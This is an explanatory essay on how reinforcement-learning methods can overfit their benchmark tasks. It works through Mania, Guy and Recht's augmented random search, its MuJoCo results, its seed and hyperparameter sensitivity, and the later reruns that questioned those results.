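# Overfitting of reinforcement-learning methods to their training task, and the argument of Mania, Guy and Recht

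## What does it mean for a reinforcement-learning method to overfit its task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, gets a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers have used it to play Atari games, make simulated robots walk and tune language models. They mostly compare learning methods by running them on a few standard simulated tasks and seeing which collects the most reward.

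A reinforcement-learning method overfits when its high score depends on peculiarities of the few tasks it was trained on, so that it does worse on the other tasks its designers meant it for. Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht raised this concern in 2018, after their simple random search matched the best published methods on a standard set of simulated robots. People use the word "overfitting" for several different problems, so whether Mania, Guy and Recht were right depends partly on which one is meant.

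### Environments, policies and methods

An environment is a simulated world with its rules and rewards. A small and much-used one is Mountain Car, which Andrew Moore introduced in his 1990 PhD thesis. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. In the version that the software library Gymnasium distributes, the agent sees the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$, and chooses at each step to push left, coast or push right ($a = 0, 1, 2$). Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page gives the rule for the next velocity:

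$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t)$$

Where the slope is steepest, gravity pulls the car back with two and a half times the force of the engine, so the car must first roll backwards up the left side to gain speed. Each step gives a reward of −1. An episode is one run from start to finish, and Gymnasium ends episodes after 200 steps, so the worst possible score is −200.

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. For Mountain Car a decent policy fits in a sentence: push in whichever direction the car is already moving. The usual measure of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it can expect to collect,

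$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Published scores usually leave the discount out and simply add up the rewards of an episode.

A reinforcement-learning method is distinct from the policy it produces. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes a learning algorithm as a process that receives an environment and produces a policy. The method is that algorithm together with its code and its hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses beforehand, such as the step size (how far each update moves the policy). Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a single trained agent to one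 rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings filled in to a subspecies of rat. Researchers who publish a new method want to make a claim about the algorithm with its settings, rather than about a single trained agent.

Training runs of the same method differ by chance. A random seed is the number that fixes all the chance events in a run, including a neural network's starting weights and the exploratory actions the agent tries. To evaluate a method, researchers train it with several seeds and plot reward against experience. The resulting learning curve shows how fast the method improves and where it levels off.

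Much of the dispute over overfitting concerns a harder set of environments, the MuJoCo locomotion tasks. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and each task rewards a jointed body for moving forward. The bodies are Swimmer, the one-legged Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. In HalfCheetah, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, the policy receives 17 numbers describing the body's posture and motion and outputs six joint torques, twenty times per simulated second. The reward at each step is forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Humanoid is larger, with 348 observed numbers and 17 torques according to Gymnasium's *Humanoid* page. Very little varies between episodes in these tasks. According to Gymnasium, the only randomness is noise added to a fixed starting state; the body, the floor and the reward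 stay the same.

Researchers still use these tasks regularly. *CFG-Policy* (October 2026), a paper on a new way to train robot policies, reports scores on five of them, and *GR2PO* (September 2026) uses Ant, Walker2d and Humanoid for both training and evaluation.

### Where the test set went

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train on one, choose hyperparameters on another, and keep the third for a final test. The final score is trustworthy because neither training nor tuning used the test examples.

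Reinforcement learning has no settled habit of testing a method outside the environment it was trained in. Researchers commonly train in a simulator, adjust the settings until the reward in that simulator goes up, and then report the reward from the same simulator. *ToyBox* (2018), a paper on testing Atari-playing agents, describes this practice and gives the obvious defence that tailoring an agent to its training environment is fine if the agent will only ever act there.

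Part of the reason is technical. Patterson and colleagues explain that supervised researchers evaluate a finished function, which they can test on held-back data, whereas in online reinforcement learning researchers evaluate the learning process itself, which happens only inside the environment, so there is no data to hold back. They can hold back whole environments instead. The Atari benchmark came with a suggestion to tune on five games and then fix the settings for the rest. Castro observes that this practice has become less common, and that papers now tend to present results on a single set of games.

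### Lucky seeds, overfitted policies, overfitted methods

Suppose someone reports that a new method scores very well on Mountain Car. The score could be misleading in at least three ways, and each can be detected with a different check.

A high score could be luck. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on a version of Mountain Car with longer episodes, using DQN, a method that trains a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. The average final score was about −425, but few agents scored close to that. Most ended near −450 and a minority near −250. A researcher who ran three seeds and happened to get two of the better agents would publish a misleadingly high average. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept the versions that scored best. On a task in which a simulated arm picks up and places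 an object, they report an average return 141 times that of the original algorithm. The three runs returned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The original averaged 6.8, so two of the three runs did worse than the original's average. Running more seeds fixes this problem without changing the environment.

The trained policy could also be too closely tied to the levels it practised on, which is called policy overfitting. A level is one generated variant of an environment. For example, a policy trained to drive in one valley may fail in a slightly steeper one, even though the same method, trained from scratch in the steeper valley, would have found a good policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 guide to the field, lists map layouts, traffic patterns and simulator bugs among the things an agent can overfit to, so it recommends holding out whole scenarios as well as seeds.

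The method itself could also be at fault. In that case, it does badly in the steeper valley however long it trains there from scratch, because its step size or its way of representing the car's position only suits the original valley. This is environment overfitting, which Mania, Guy and Recht suspected. Running more seeds in the original valley will not reveal it, because even a thousand runs only give a very precise estimate of how the method does in that valley. Testing the finished policy on new levels does not settle the matter either, since a sound method can still produce a narrow policy if it trains on only one level.

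### Fitting and overfitting

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) give the standard definitions in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the premise that almost nobody cares about a benchmark score for its own sake. For example, a good Mountain Car policy has little practical use. The experiment stands in for a target distribution, which is the range of conditions in which the method is supposed to work. Evaluation overfitting is any case where an algorithm does well in the evaluation but not in the target distribution.

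Under that heading they distinguish two cases. In data overfitting, the learned function is so customised to one set of data that it fails on fresh data from the same environment. In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm is so customised to the evaluation environment that it performs poorly on others "for which it was intended". Their data overfitting corresponds to policy overfitting if we count the levels of a game as samples from one larger environment. "Policy overfitting" is the more convenient name here because the policy is what has overfitted.

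Mania, Guy and Recht credit Falkenauer with raising the problem earlier. His paper *On method overfitting* (1998) argues that concentrating on one set of benchmark problems can easily lead to publications of limited general use. The argument arose from a dispute over heuristics for hard optimisation problems, not reinforcement learning. Gent, whose earlier paper had set off the exchange, replied in *A Response to "On method overfitting"* (1999) that if special-purpose methods can overfit a benchmark, general ones can too. That seems right, and it matters here because researchers almost always present reinforcement-learning methods as general.

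An obvious objection to all this is that specialisation is often good engineering. Someone who builds a controller for helicopters should use what is known about helicopters. Whiteson and colleagues agree, and call this fitting: customising an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it. Overfitting means customising it to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution. In symbols, let $S(A, e)$ be the average score of method $A$ when it learns in environment $e$, let $e_0$ be the benchmark and $\mu$ the target distribution. A change from $A$ to $A'$ overfits if

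$$S(A', e_0) > S(A, e_0) \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mu}[S(A', e)] < \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mu}[S(A, e)]$$

and it fits if the right-hand comparison goes the other way, whatever happens outside $\mu$. (The averages only make sense if the environments score reward on comparable scales, which they often don't. Mountain Car could just as well charge −1,000 per step.)

The same tweak can therefore be fitting or overfitting, depending on what the researcher claims for it. The defence in *ToyBox* is sound for someone whose target is a single environment, but Whiteson and colleagues point out that such a person may not need reinforcement learning. Learning from experience is for reducing uncertainty about which environment one is in. With only one possible environment, a planning method could compute a policy directly from its rules. Most papers also make claims about more than a single environment,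 if only by implication. For example, the full title of *GR2PO* refers to "Continuous Robot Control", which implies a much broader scope than three simulated bodies.

The strict definition also misses a tweak that raises the benchmark score but makes no difference anywhere else. Such a tweak does no harm in the target distribution, so the inequality above does not cover it, yet a reader who took it for a general advance would be just as wrong. The broader notion of evaluation overfitting covers a method that scores well on the benchmark and poorly elsewhere for this reason. Accusations of overfitting in the literature often seem to refer to this milder case.

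### A learner that does not learn

Whiteson and colleagues illustrate environment overfitting with an extreme example. In a comparison of learning methods on Mountain Car, someone could enter a program with the well-known best policy already written into it. The program would follow that policy from the first episode, whereas a learning method has to find the flag before it can improve. According to Patterson and colleagues, even good older methods needed a few thousand steps to finish their first episode when episodes had no cut-off. If methods are scored by their average reward over the whole of learning, no method that has to learn the policy can beat the program.

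If the codes for "left" and "right" are swapped, the built-in policy pushes against the car's motion nearly all the time and never gets out of the valley, while a real learner starts again and works out the new controls. A comparison in the original environment alone would rank the built-in policy first and would not show that it doesn't learn.

Milder versions of that program are hard to avoid. Whiteson and colleagues note that a designer's knowledge of the environment can enter through the state representation, the learning rate and the initial value function (the method's starting guesses about future reward). A researcher who knows that the car's position always lies between −1.2 and 0.6 and scales the inputs to match has already supplied part of the solution. They stress that this is usually unintentional, and they accept that results on one environment can mean something if the designers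 honestly try to ignore what they know. But they object that outsiders cannot check whether the designers did this, so a better score might reflect a better learning algorithm or just a better-informed designer.

### Why simulators make it worse

Any learning algorithm can overfit in this way. Whiteson and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is especially exposed, and the reason is the simulator.

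A supervised-learning researcher has a limited data set and cannot be sure exactly what distribution it came from. To do well on new data, the algorithm has to cope with the whole range of distributions that could plausibly have produced the old data, which gives some protection against overfitting to any one of them. A reinforcement-learning researcher can generate as many episodes as the computing budget allows. This prevents overfitting to the data, at least where the simulator keeps producing new situations, but the episodes all come from the same environment. Each time the researcher adjusts the step size or the state representation and checks the reward, they learn a little more about the conditions of the final test, and by the time they run it they may have almost no uncertainty left. One proposed remedy is to score methods on many environments drawn at random.

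Repeated attempts also inflate scores by plain chance. If $\bar G_h$ is the measured average score of hyperparameter setting $h$ and $G$ the score of a single run, then, as Patterson and colleagues show,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar G_h\right] \ge \max_h \mathbb{E}[G \mid h]$$

Among a hundred equally good settings, the highest-scoring one will look better than it is, and among a thousand it will look better still. Retraining with that setting on new seeds removes this bias but not the customisation, because the setting may be the best one for that simulator and still be a poor choice elsewhere.

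This argument concerns what designers can do and gives no estimate of how often they do it. But the number of attempts has grown since 2011. For a single run on a single task, the search by Li and colleagues considers around 230 candidate programs, screens them with short training runs, and trains the five best at full length with three seeds each. It then reports the top scorer by the same score that selected it. The evolved program beat its starting point on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, but this is about the result one would expect from such a search even if it had found nothing general. Better evidence of generality is that separate searches on different tasks kept arriving at similar changes. In 16 of the 17 winning variants of one algorithm, the error measure had been replaced with one less sensitive to extreme values. Li and colleagues also report that some winning programs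 did well on tasks outside their own search, which counts against environment overfitting.

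## How does augmented random search work, and how well did it score?

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht looked for the simplest method that could solve the MuJoCo locomotion tasks. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), makes small random changes to a policy's weights, runs the changed policies, and moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward.

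Mania and colleagues combined random search with linear policies, taking each idea from a paper published the year before. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, had trained neural networks on these tasks by randomly changing the weights, an approach known as evolution strategies (ES). Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, had made the same simulated bodies walk using linear policies instead of neural networks. They still trained those policies with a policy-gradient method, which tries varied actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely.

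### Linear policies

A linear policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the observations. It can be written $a = Mx$, where $x$ is the list of observations, $a$ the list of torques and $M$ a table of weights. HalfCheetah has 17 observations and 6 torques, so $M$ has 102 weights. The neural networks that Salimans and colleagues used, with two hidden layers of 64 units, need about 5,700 weights for the same task.

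The policies in ARS have no memory and no randomness, so the same observation always gives the same torques.

### Basic random search

Underneath ARS is a procedure that Mania and colleagues call basic random search. They note that it is at least 50 years old and that several research communities have rediscovered it under different names. It starts with all weights at zero and then repeats three steps:

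1. Draw $N$ random directions $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$. Each is a table of the same shape as $M$, filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each direction, run one episode with the weights $M + \nu\delta_k$ and one with $M - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. Call the total rewards $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
3. Update the weights:

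$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If adding $\delta_k$ earned more than subtracting it, the weights move along $\delta_k$, and if it earned less they move the other way. On average the update points in the direction in which reward rises most steeply, or more exactly in which a slightly blurred version of it does, where the blurring comes from averaging over small changes to the weights.

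ARS uses only the total reward of each episode. It doesn't need to identify which action earned the reward, and it never differentiates through the policy or the simulator. People still choose ARS for this reason. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) models a simulated rat's controller on biological circuits and trains it with ARS, citing the method's few hyperparameters and its ability to keep some weights frozen or restricted to one sign.

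A small linear policy in a long episode is a favourable case for random search over weights, which many researchers had believed was hopelessly wasteful. A policy-gradient method varies the actions, and an episode of HalfCheetah contains 6 torques at each of 1,000 steps, or 6,000 numbers. Random search varies only the policy's 102 weights. In *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) proved for simple cases that the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of weights when searching over weights, and on the number of action components and the length of the episode when searching over actions. The number of weights is only a rough guide, though, since Salimans and colleagues got slightly better results on Atari games with larger networks than with smaller ones.

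### The three additions

ARS adds three things to this procedure. In the ninth part of the blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht describes how the last two came about.

The first is to divide each update by the standard deviation of the rewards it uses, written $\sigma_R$. A fixed step size works badly because the rewards become more spread out during training. Once a Humanoid policy walks well, a small change to its weights can make the body fall over early, so some runs earn thousands of points more than others. Mania and colleagues estimate that without the division, ARS would take steps a thousand times larger at iteration 300 than at the start. The division also means that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the update unchanged, which may be part of why a step size of 0.02 worked for both Swimmer, where good scores are in the hundreds, and Humanoid, where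 they are in the thousands.

According to Recht, a simple version of random search reached the published reward thresholds on five of the six tasks, but on Humanoid it achieved nothing of interest, whatever settings Guy and Mania tried. Mania then noticed that many reinforcement-learning papers rescale the observations before feeding them to the network. ARS does this by keeping a running mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$ for each observed number, and the policy becomes

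$$a = M\,\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Suppose one observation ranges from 90 to 100 and another from −1 to 1. Changing the first one's weight by 0.01 shifts the action by up to 1, but the same change to the second one's weight shifts it by at most 0.01. Random changes of equal size would mostly test the first observation. Rescaling the observations makes both count about equally. With rescaling, ARS could train the Humanoid.

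It was still slow on Walker2d and Ant, where it needed two to three times as many episodes as competing methods. The last addition is to discard the worst directions before updating. ARS ranks the directions by the better of their two rewards, $\max(r_k^+, r_k^-)$, and uses only the top $b$. The idea is that if a direction earned little both ways, the weights should probably not move along it at all. The full update is

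$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_{(k)}^+ - r_{(k)}^-\right)\delta_{(k)}$$

where $(k)$ marks the $k$-th best direction and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the $2b$ rewards that remain.

Mania and colleagues name four versions of the method. V1 only divides by $\sigma_R$, and V2 also rescales observations. V1-t and V2-t do the same but keep only the top directions. They admit that they have no theory of what dropping directions does. They note that V2-t with $b = N$ is the same as V2, so tuned V2-t cannot do worse than V2. This holds for the runs used in tuning, but not necessarily for new seeds or tasks.

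### One update by hand

Take a policy with a single weight and two random directions, $\delta_1 = 1.0$ and $\delta_2 = -0.5$. Suppose the four episodes give these rewards:

| Direction | Reward when added | Reward when subtracted | Difference | Difference × direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 2 |

For both directions, raising the weight earned more reward than lowering it. Adding −0.5 lowered the weight and earned 5, while subtracting it raised the weight and earned 9. The last column sums to 6, so basic random search would raise the weight by $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\times 6 = 3\alpha$.

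V1 also divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards. Their mean is 8.5 and their standard deviation is 2.5, so the weight moves by

$$\frac{\alpha}{2 \times 2.5}\times 6 = 1.2\,\alpha$$

V1-t with $b = 1$ keeps only the direction whose better reward is higher. That is 1.0, since 12 beats 9. The two remaining rewards, 12 and 8, have a standard deviation of 2, and the weight moves by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 \times 2}\times 4 = 2\,\alpha$$

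With a single direction, the update is always $2\alpha$ times that direction, up to the sign. The update is divided by the standard deviation of the two rewards, which is half the difference between them, so the size of the difference cancels out. Mania and colleagues used one direction per update on Swimmer, so their method there tried two opposite changes and took a step towards whichever did better.

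### The survival bonus

Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid give a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step on which the body hasn't fallen. In the 2018 version of Humanoid, the bonus was 5 per step. A Humanoid that stood still for a whole episode of 1,000 steps would collect nearly 5,000, while one that lurched forward and fell after 200 steps would get only 1,000 from the bonus. Early attempts at walking usually end in a fall, so the bonus steers the search away from them, and ARS tended to get stuck on policies that stood still.

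Mania and colleagues suspect that the bonus was meant to help methods with random actions, which keep the body moving anyway. They subtracted it from the reward during training and added it back for the final scoring. They also raised the threshold for success on Humanoid to 6,000, which the ES paper had used. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used 5,280, which is not far above the reward for standing still.

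The ARS scores are therefore on the same scale as those of other methods, but ARS was trained on a different reward. This is a modest case of the tailoring that Whiteson and colleagues had warned about. Anyone who uses ARS on a new task has to decide again whether to offset the bonus. SB3-Contrib, a library that includes ARS, has a setting for the offset, which is zero by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, older versions of the environments gave the bonus on every step, even when the robot was "unhealthy", so scores from different versions are not exactly comparable.

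### What ARS kept from evolution strategies and what it dropped

ARS and ES use the same basic method. Both test each random change in both directions, and both give every machine the same store of random numbers so that the machines do not have to send each other whole sets of weights.

ES has more components than ARS. Salimans and colleagues replaced the rewards with their ranks so that one extreme episode could not dominate an update. Mania and colleagues note that ES also passes the update through Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight separately. ES used neural networks as policies, and for Swimmer and Hopper it restricted each torque to ten possible values to encourage more varied behaviour. ARS uses the rewards themselves, updates the weights without Adam, leaves the torques unrestricted and trains a linear policy.

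Mania and colleagues object that ranking and Adam change the direction of the update, which makes it hard to tell what ES is maximising. The objection doesn't apply to V1, since dividing by $\sigma_R$ changes only the length of the step, but it does apply to V2-t, since discarding directions also changes where the update points.

### The three-seed comparison

At the time, researchers commonly evaluated a method on three random seeds, and Mania and colleagues did the same to compare ARS fairly with competing methods. They drew three seeds at random and fixed them. For each task, they ran ARS three times on each setting in a grid of hyperparameters and reported the setting that reached the reward threshold in the fewest episodes on average. They took the results for the competing methods from those methods' own papers.

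The table shows the average number of episodes needed to reach the threshold on five of the tasks. Natural gradient is the policy-gradient method that Rajeswaran and colleagues used. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is a related and very popular method, used here with a neural network.

| Task | Threshold | ARS V1 | ARS V2 | ARS V2-t | Natural gradient, linear | TRPO, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
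| Hopper | 3,120 | 89,493 | 3,013 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 10,240 | 2,720 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 392,000 | 89,600 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 101,066 | 60,533 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | not reached | 142,600 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

V2-t needed the fewest episodes on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. TRPO needed fewer on Walker2d, and ARS and the natural gradient were about level on Humanoid. The additions in V2-t cut the number of episodes on Hopper by a factor of 45 compared with V1, and most of that reduction came from rescaling the observations.

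ARS also beat ES on all four tasks for which the ES paper gave figures. On Hopper, ARS took 2 million time steps and ES took 31.6 million. On HalfCheetah, ARS took about 0.6 million and ES took 2.9 million. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the ARS paper, called the results "startling".

In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of the paper, Mania, Guy and Recht reasonably argue that copying published results favors the rival methods as much as possible, since other people often fail to reproduce such results. But ARS had an advantage in tuning. Mania, Guy and Recht chose its settings separately for each task, whereas Salimans and colleagues had used one set for all the MuJoCo tasks apart from a single on-off choice, and Rajeswaran and colleagues had kept the same step size throughout. The thresholds also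 favored ARS. Except on Humanoid, they came from Rajeswaran and colleagues, who had set them at 90% of the final score of their own linear policies. The comparison therefore measures how quickly a method reaches a score that a linear policy can reach, and doesn't count the much higher final score that a slower method might achieve.

### Where ARS lost

That difference shows up when the methods are compared by the reward they reach after a fixed amount of experience. After 10 million time steps on HalfCheetah, ARS averaged 5,024. SAC (soft actor-critic), a neural-network method that reuses old experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, reached about 11,500. DDPG and soft Q-learning, which also use neural networks, beat ARS on that task too, with about 6,500 and 8,000. On Ant, SAC was also ahead, with about 2,500 compared with 2,072 for ARS.

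On Walker2d, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the successor to TRPO, scored about 3,500 after a million steps, while ARS scored 894. After five million steps, ARS reached 4,205 and overtook SAC, which had about 3,500. On Hopper, ARS scored higher than every rival method.

ARS had its largest advantage on Swimmer, where V1 reached the threshold of 325 in 100 episodes. The natural gradient needed 1,450, and TRPO never reached it. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) later traced this gap to a badly chosen discount factor $\gamma$, which methods like TRPO typically set to 0.99. A Swimmer episode lasts 1,000 steps, and $0.99^{1000}$ is about 0.00004, so the end of the episode counts for almost nothing. The best policy under that objective flings the tail forward for a burst of speed and then stays stuck. The trained policies did quite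 well on the discounted reward, but the benchmark scored them on the undiscounted sum. ARS avoided the problem because it optimizes the undiscounted sum. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, Franceschetti and colleagues got TRPO, SAC and two other methods above 300. The Swimmer result is thus poor evidence that random search learns better than TRPO, since most of the gap came from a discount factor that anyone could have changed.

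### Maximum rewards and computing time

Mania and colleagues also list the highest average reward ARS achieved on each task: 365 on Swimmer, 3,909 on Hopper, 6,722 on HalfCheetah, 11,389 on Walker2d, 5,146 on Ant and 11,600 on Humanoid. The Walker2d and Humanoid figures were well above anything they had found in the literature. These figures are strong evidence that linear policies can perform well, since one good policy is enough to show that. But each is the maximum over all the settings they tried and all three seeds, so someone running ARS should not expect to match them.

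ARS was also cheap. To reach 6,000 on Humanoid, it took a median of 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors. According to Salimans and colleagues, ES needed 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, or about 11 hours on a single machine with 18. In total processor time:

| Method | Processors | Median time | Total processor time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ES | 18 | 657 minutes | 197 hours |
| ES | 1,440 | 10 minutes | 240 hours |
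| ARS V2 | 48 | 21 minutes | 16 hours |
| ARS V2 | 18 (faster machine) | 41 minutes | 12 hours |
| ARS V2 | 18 (slower machine) | 57 minutes | 17 hours |

The abstract of the March 2018 paper puts the advantage at "at least 15 times". The runs on 18 processors give a ratio between about 12 and 16, depending on the machine, and nobody recorded which processors the 18-core ES run used. Even at the low end, the saving allowed Mania and colleagues to repeat the experiment far more often than was usual.

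### A hundred seeds

Mania, Guy and Recht drew 100 new random seeds and ran augmented random search (ARS) on every task, using the settings they had chosen with the original three seeds. ARS trained a successful policy about 70% of the time or more on five of the tasks, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d.

The Walker2d result is hard to reconcile with the three-seed table, in which all three seeds must have reached the threshold, since ARS is listed as taking 24,000 episodes on average. If each seed has a one-in-five chance, three fresh seeds would all succeed less than 1% of the time ($0.2^3 = 0.008$), though this calculation is rough because the two tests may define success differently. Tuning is a likely explanation. The published grid for Walker2d contains four step sizes, four sizes of random change, four values of $N$ and three of $b$, which makes up to 192 combinations, and the table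 reports whichever did best on those three seeds. With that many attempts, it wouldn't be surprising to find a setting that happened to suit all three. The actual search was probably a little larger than the published grids, because a few of the winning settings, such as $N = 4$ for Hopper, don't appear in them.

Some of the unsuccessful runs were slow and would have reached a high reward with more training. Others had settled on a way of moving that no small change to the weights could improve. Recht reports that training on Humanoid was slow for almost a quarter of the seeds, even with settings that had looked good. On the seeds that trained slowly, the Humanoid ended up hopping on one leg, walking backwards or moving in a swirling motion. He says even the policy that scored 11,600 had a "very goofy gait" that might not work on a real robot.

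These results changed how Mania and colleagues presented their paper. In the March 2018 abstract, they emphasised that ARS matched the state of the art. In the conference version, they wrote that it did so under the usual evaluation, and that a more rigorous evaluation showed that the usual one was optimistic.

### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

To test how much the settings mattered, Mania and colleagues examined all the training runs from the tuning stage, including those with bad settings. The success rates were similar to those of the hundred-seed test, which had used only the best settings. The median reward was noticeably lower only on Ant and Humanoid. They conclude that ARS is not very sensitive to its hyperparameters, in the sense that changing the settings hurts performance about as much as changing the seed.

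This is a fairly weak sense of "insensitive", because a different seed usually meant failure on Walker2d and matching that failure rate is not much of an achievement. The grids were also narrow, with all the step sizes between 0.01 and 0.03, a range somebody had already found to be promising. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a user started with a step size of 0.1 on an unfamiliar robot.

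ARS was most stable on HalfCheetah, across both seeds and settings. Mania and colleagues point out that researchers often use this task to test how stable their methods are, and that the SAC paper tested sensitivity to seeds only on HalfCheetah.

### A later test by other researchers

In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) reran ARS to compare it with a simple method of their own. They used ten seeds, a million time steps and a newer version of the tasks, and removed the survival bonus for ARS, as the original paper had done. They took the settings for all the methods from the original papers, but corrected the discount factor on Swimmer. The table compares their averages with the 2018 figures for ARS at the same number of steps.

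| Task | ARS in 2018, three seeds | ARS in 2023, ten seeds | SAC in 2023, ten seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 361 | 267 | 240 |
| Hopper | 3,047 | 2,538 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,345 | 2,195 | 10,538 |
| Walker2d | 894 | 444 | 3,192 |

ARS scored lower than in 2018 on all four tasks. Some of the drop is to be expected, because Mania and colleagues took their figures from the highest point of the average learning curve, using settings they had tuned on the same three seeds. The drop was small on HalfCheetah, the most stable task, and proportionally largest on Walker2d, the least stable.

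SAC did much better in these runs than in the 2018 comparison, scoring nearly as high on HalfCheetah after one million steps as it had after ten million in 2018. On Ant, which the 2018 paper did not report at this number of steps, SAC beat ARS by 4,514 to 1,241. Of the five tasks Raffin and colleagues tested, ARS beat SAC only on Swimmer. But ARS ran much faster, taking five minutes for a million steps of HalfCheetah on an ordinary processor, while SAC took 80 minutes, or 30 with a graphics card.

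## Why might a gain on one task be overfitting, according to Mania, Guy and Recht?

Mania and colleagues matched the best published methods with a simple one and concluded that something was wrong with the way researchers measured progress. Their argument is about sample complexity, the number of episodes or time steps a method needs to reach a given reward. They think this number should give some idea of how many episodes or time steps the method would need on a new, unseen task, and they doubt that the published numbers do.

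### From a learning curve to a new task

Mania, Guy and Recht start their argument with running times. A program could "sort" the list 3, 1, 2 by printing 1, 2, 3. It would be very fast, but nobody could infer from its speed how long sorting another list would take, because the programmer has already done the sorting. Mania and colleagues say that a running time is meaningful only if researchers measure it on a family of problems or clearly restrict which algorithms can compete. In their view, reinforcement-learning researchers usually do neither, and treat a simulated task like Walker2d as the whole problem when it is only one instance.

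Researchers can also try any number of hyperparameter settings on that instance and add or remove parts of the algorithm. They then publish the learning curve of the best version, which starts at zero episodes and leaves out those used in the search. For ARS on Walker2d, the published figure is 24,000 episodes. The search used three seeds for each of up to 192 combinations of settings, which would have taken about 13.8 million episodes even if every run had been that short. Mania and colleagues ask whether a fair measurement should include those episodes.

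A low published figure may therefore mean that the method learns quickly in general, or that the researchers found settings with which it learns this one task quickly. In the second case, the figure is a poor guide to how quickly the method would learn a new task.

Mania, Guy and Recht use the last addition to ARS, which discards the worst directions before each update, as an example of how tuning can make a method look more efficient than it is. The version with this addition, V2-t, has one more number to tune than V2, which was already competitive. V2 needed 3.7 times as many episodes as V2-t on Walker2d, 2.9 times as many on Ant, and about 1.5 times as many on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They add that most rival methods have far more settings than ARS, and that the shape of a neural network is itself a setting.

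I think the V2-t example is weaker than they suggest, since discarding bad directions could be a real improvement that helps on many tasks. But V2-t also had more chances to do well. On Walker2d, the published grid contains 64 settings for V2 and up to three times as many for V2-t. Running both versions on new seeds would have shown how much of the gain was luck, but Mania and colleagues used only V2-t on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant in their hundred-seed test.

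Mania, Guy and Recht say only that "the community may be overfitting to this small suite of tests", because new instances are hard to generate. They did not measure how much worse the competing methods did on held-out tasks. Recht (2018) goes slightly further in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, saying that having only a few benchmarks encourages overfitting, but this is still a claim about incentives.

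### Gradient descent in one step

Mania and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about gradient descent, a standard way of finding the lowest point of a function. Gradient descent repeatedly moves downhill by the slope multiplied by a step size $\eta$. Take the function

$$f(x) = \frac{a}{2}(x-2)^2$$

It is lowest at $x = 2$, and $a$ determines how steep it is. The slope at $x$ is $a(x-2)$, so each step changes $x$ to

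$$x - \eta\, a\,(x-2)$$

Suppose a researcher starts at $x = 10$ with $a = 4$, and finds by trial and error that a step size of 0.25 works best. The table shows what happens when the researcher uses the same step size for other values of $a$.

| $a$ | Slope at 10 | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 80 | −10 | 20 |

With $a = 4$, the method reaches the answer immediately. With $a = 1$, it approaches the answer slowly, and with $a = 10$, it overshoots by more each time and never reaches the answer.

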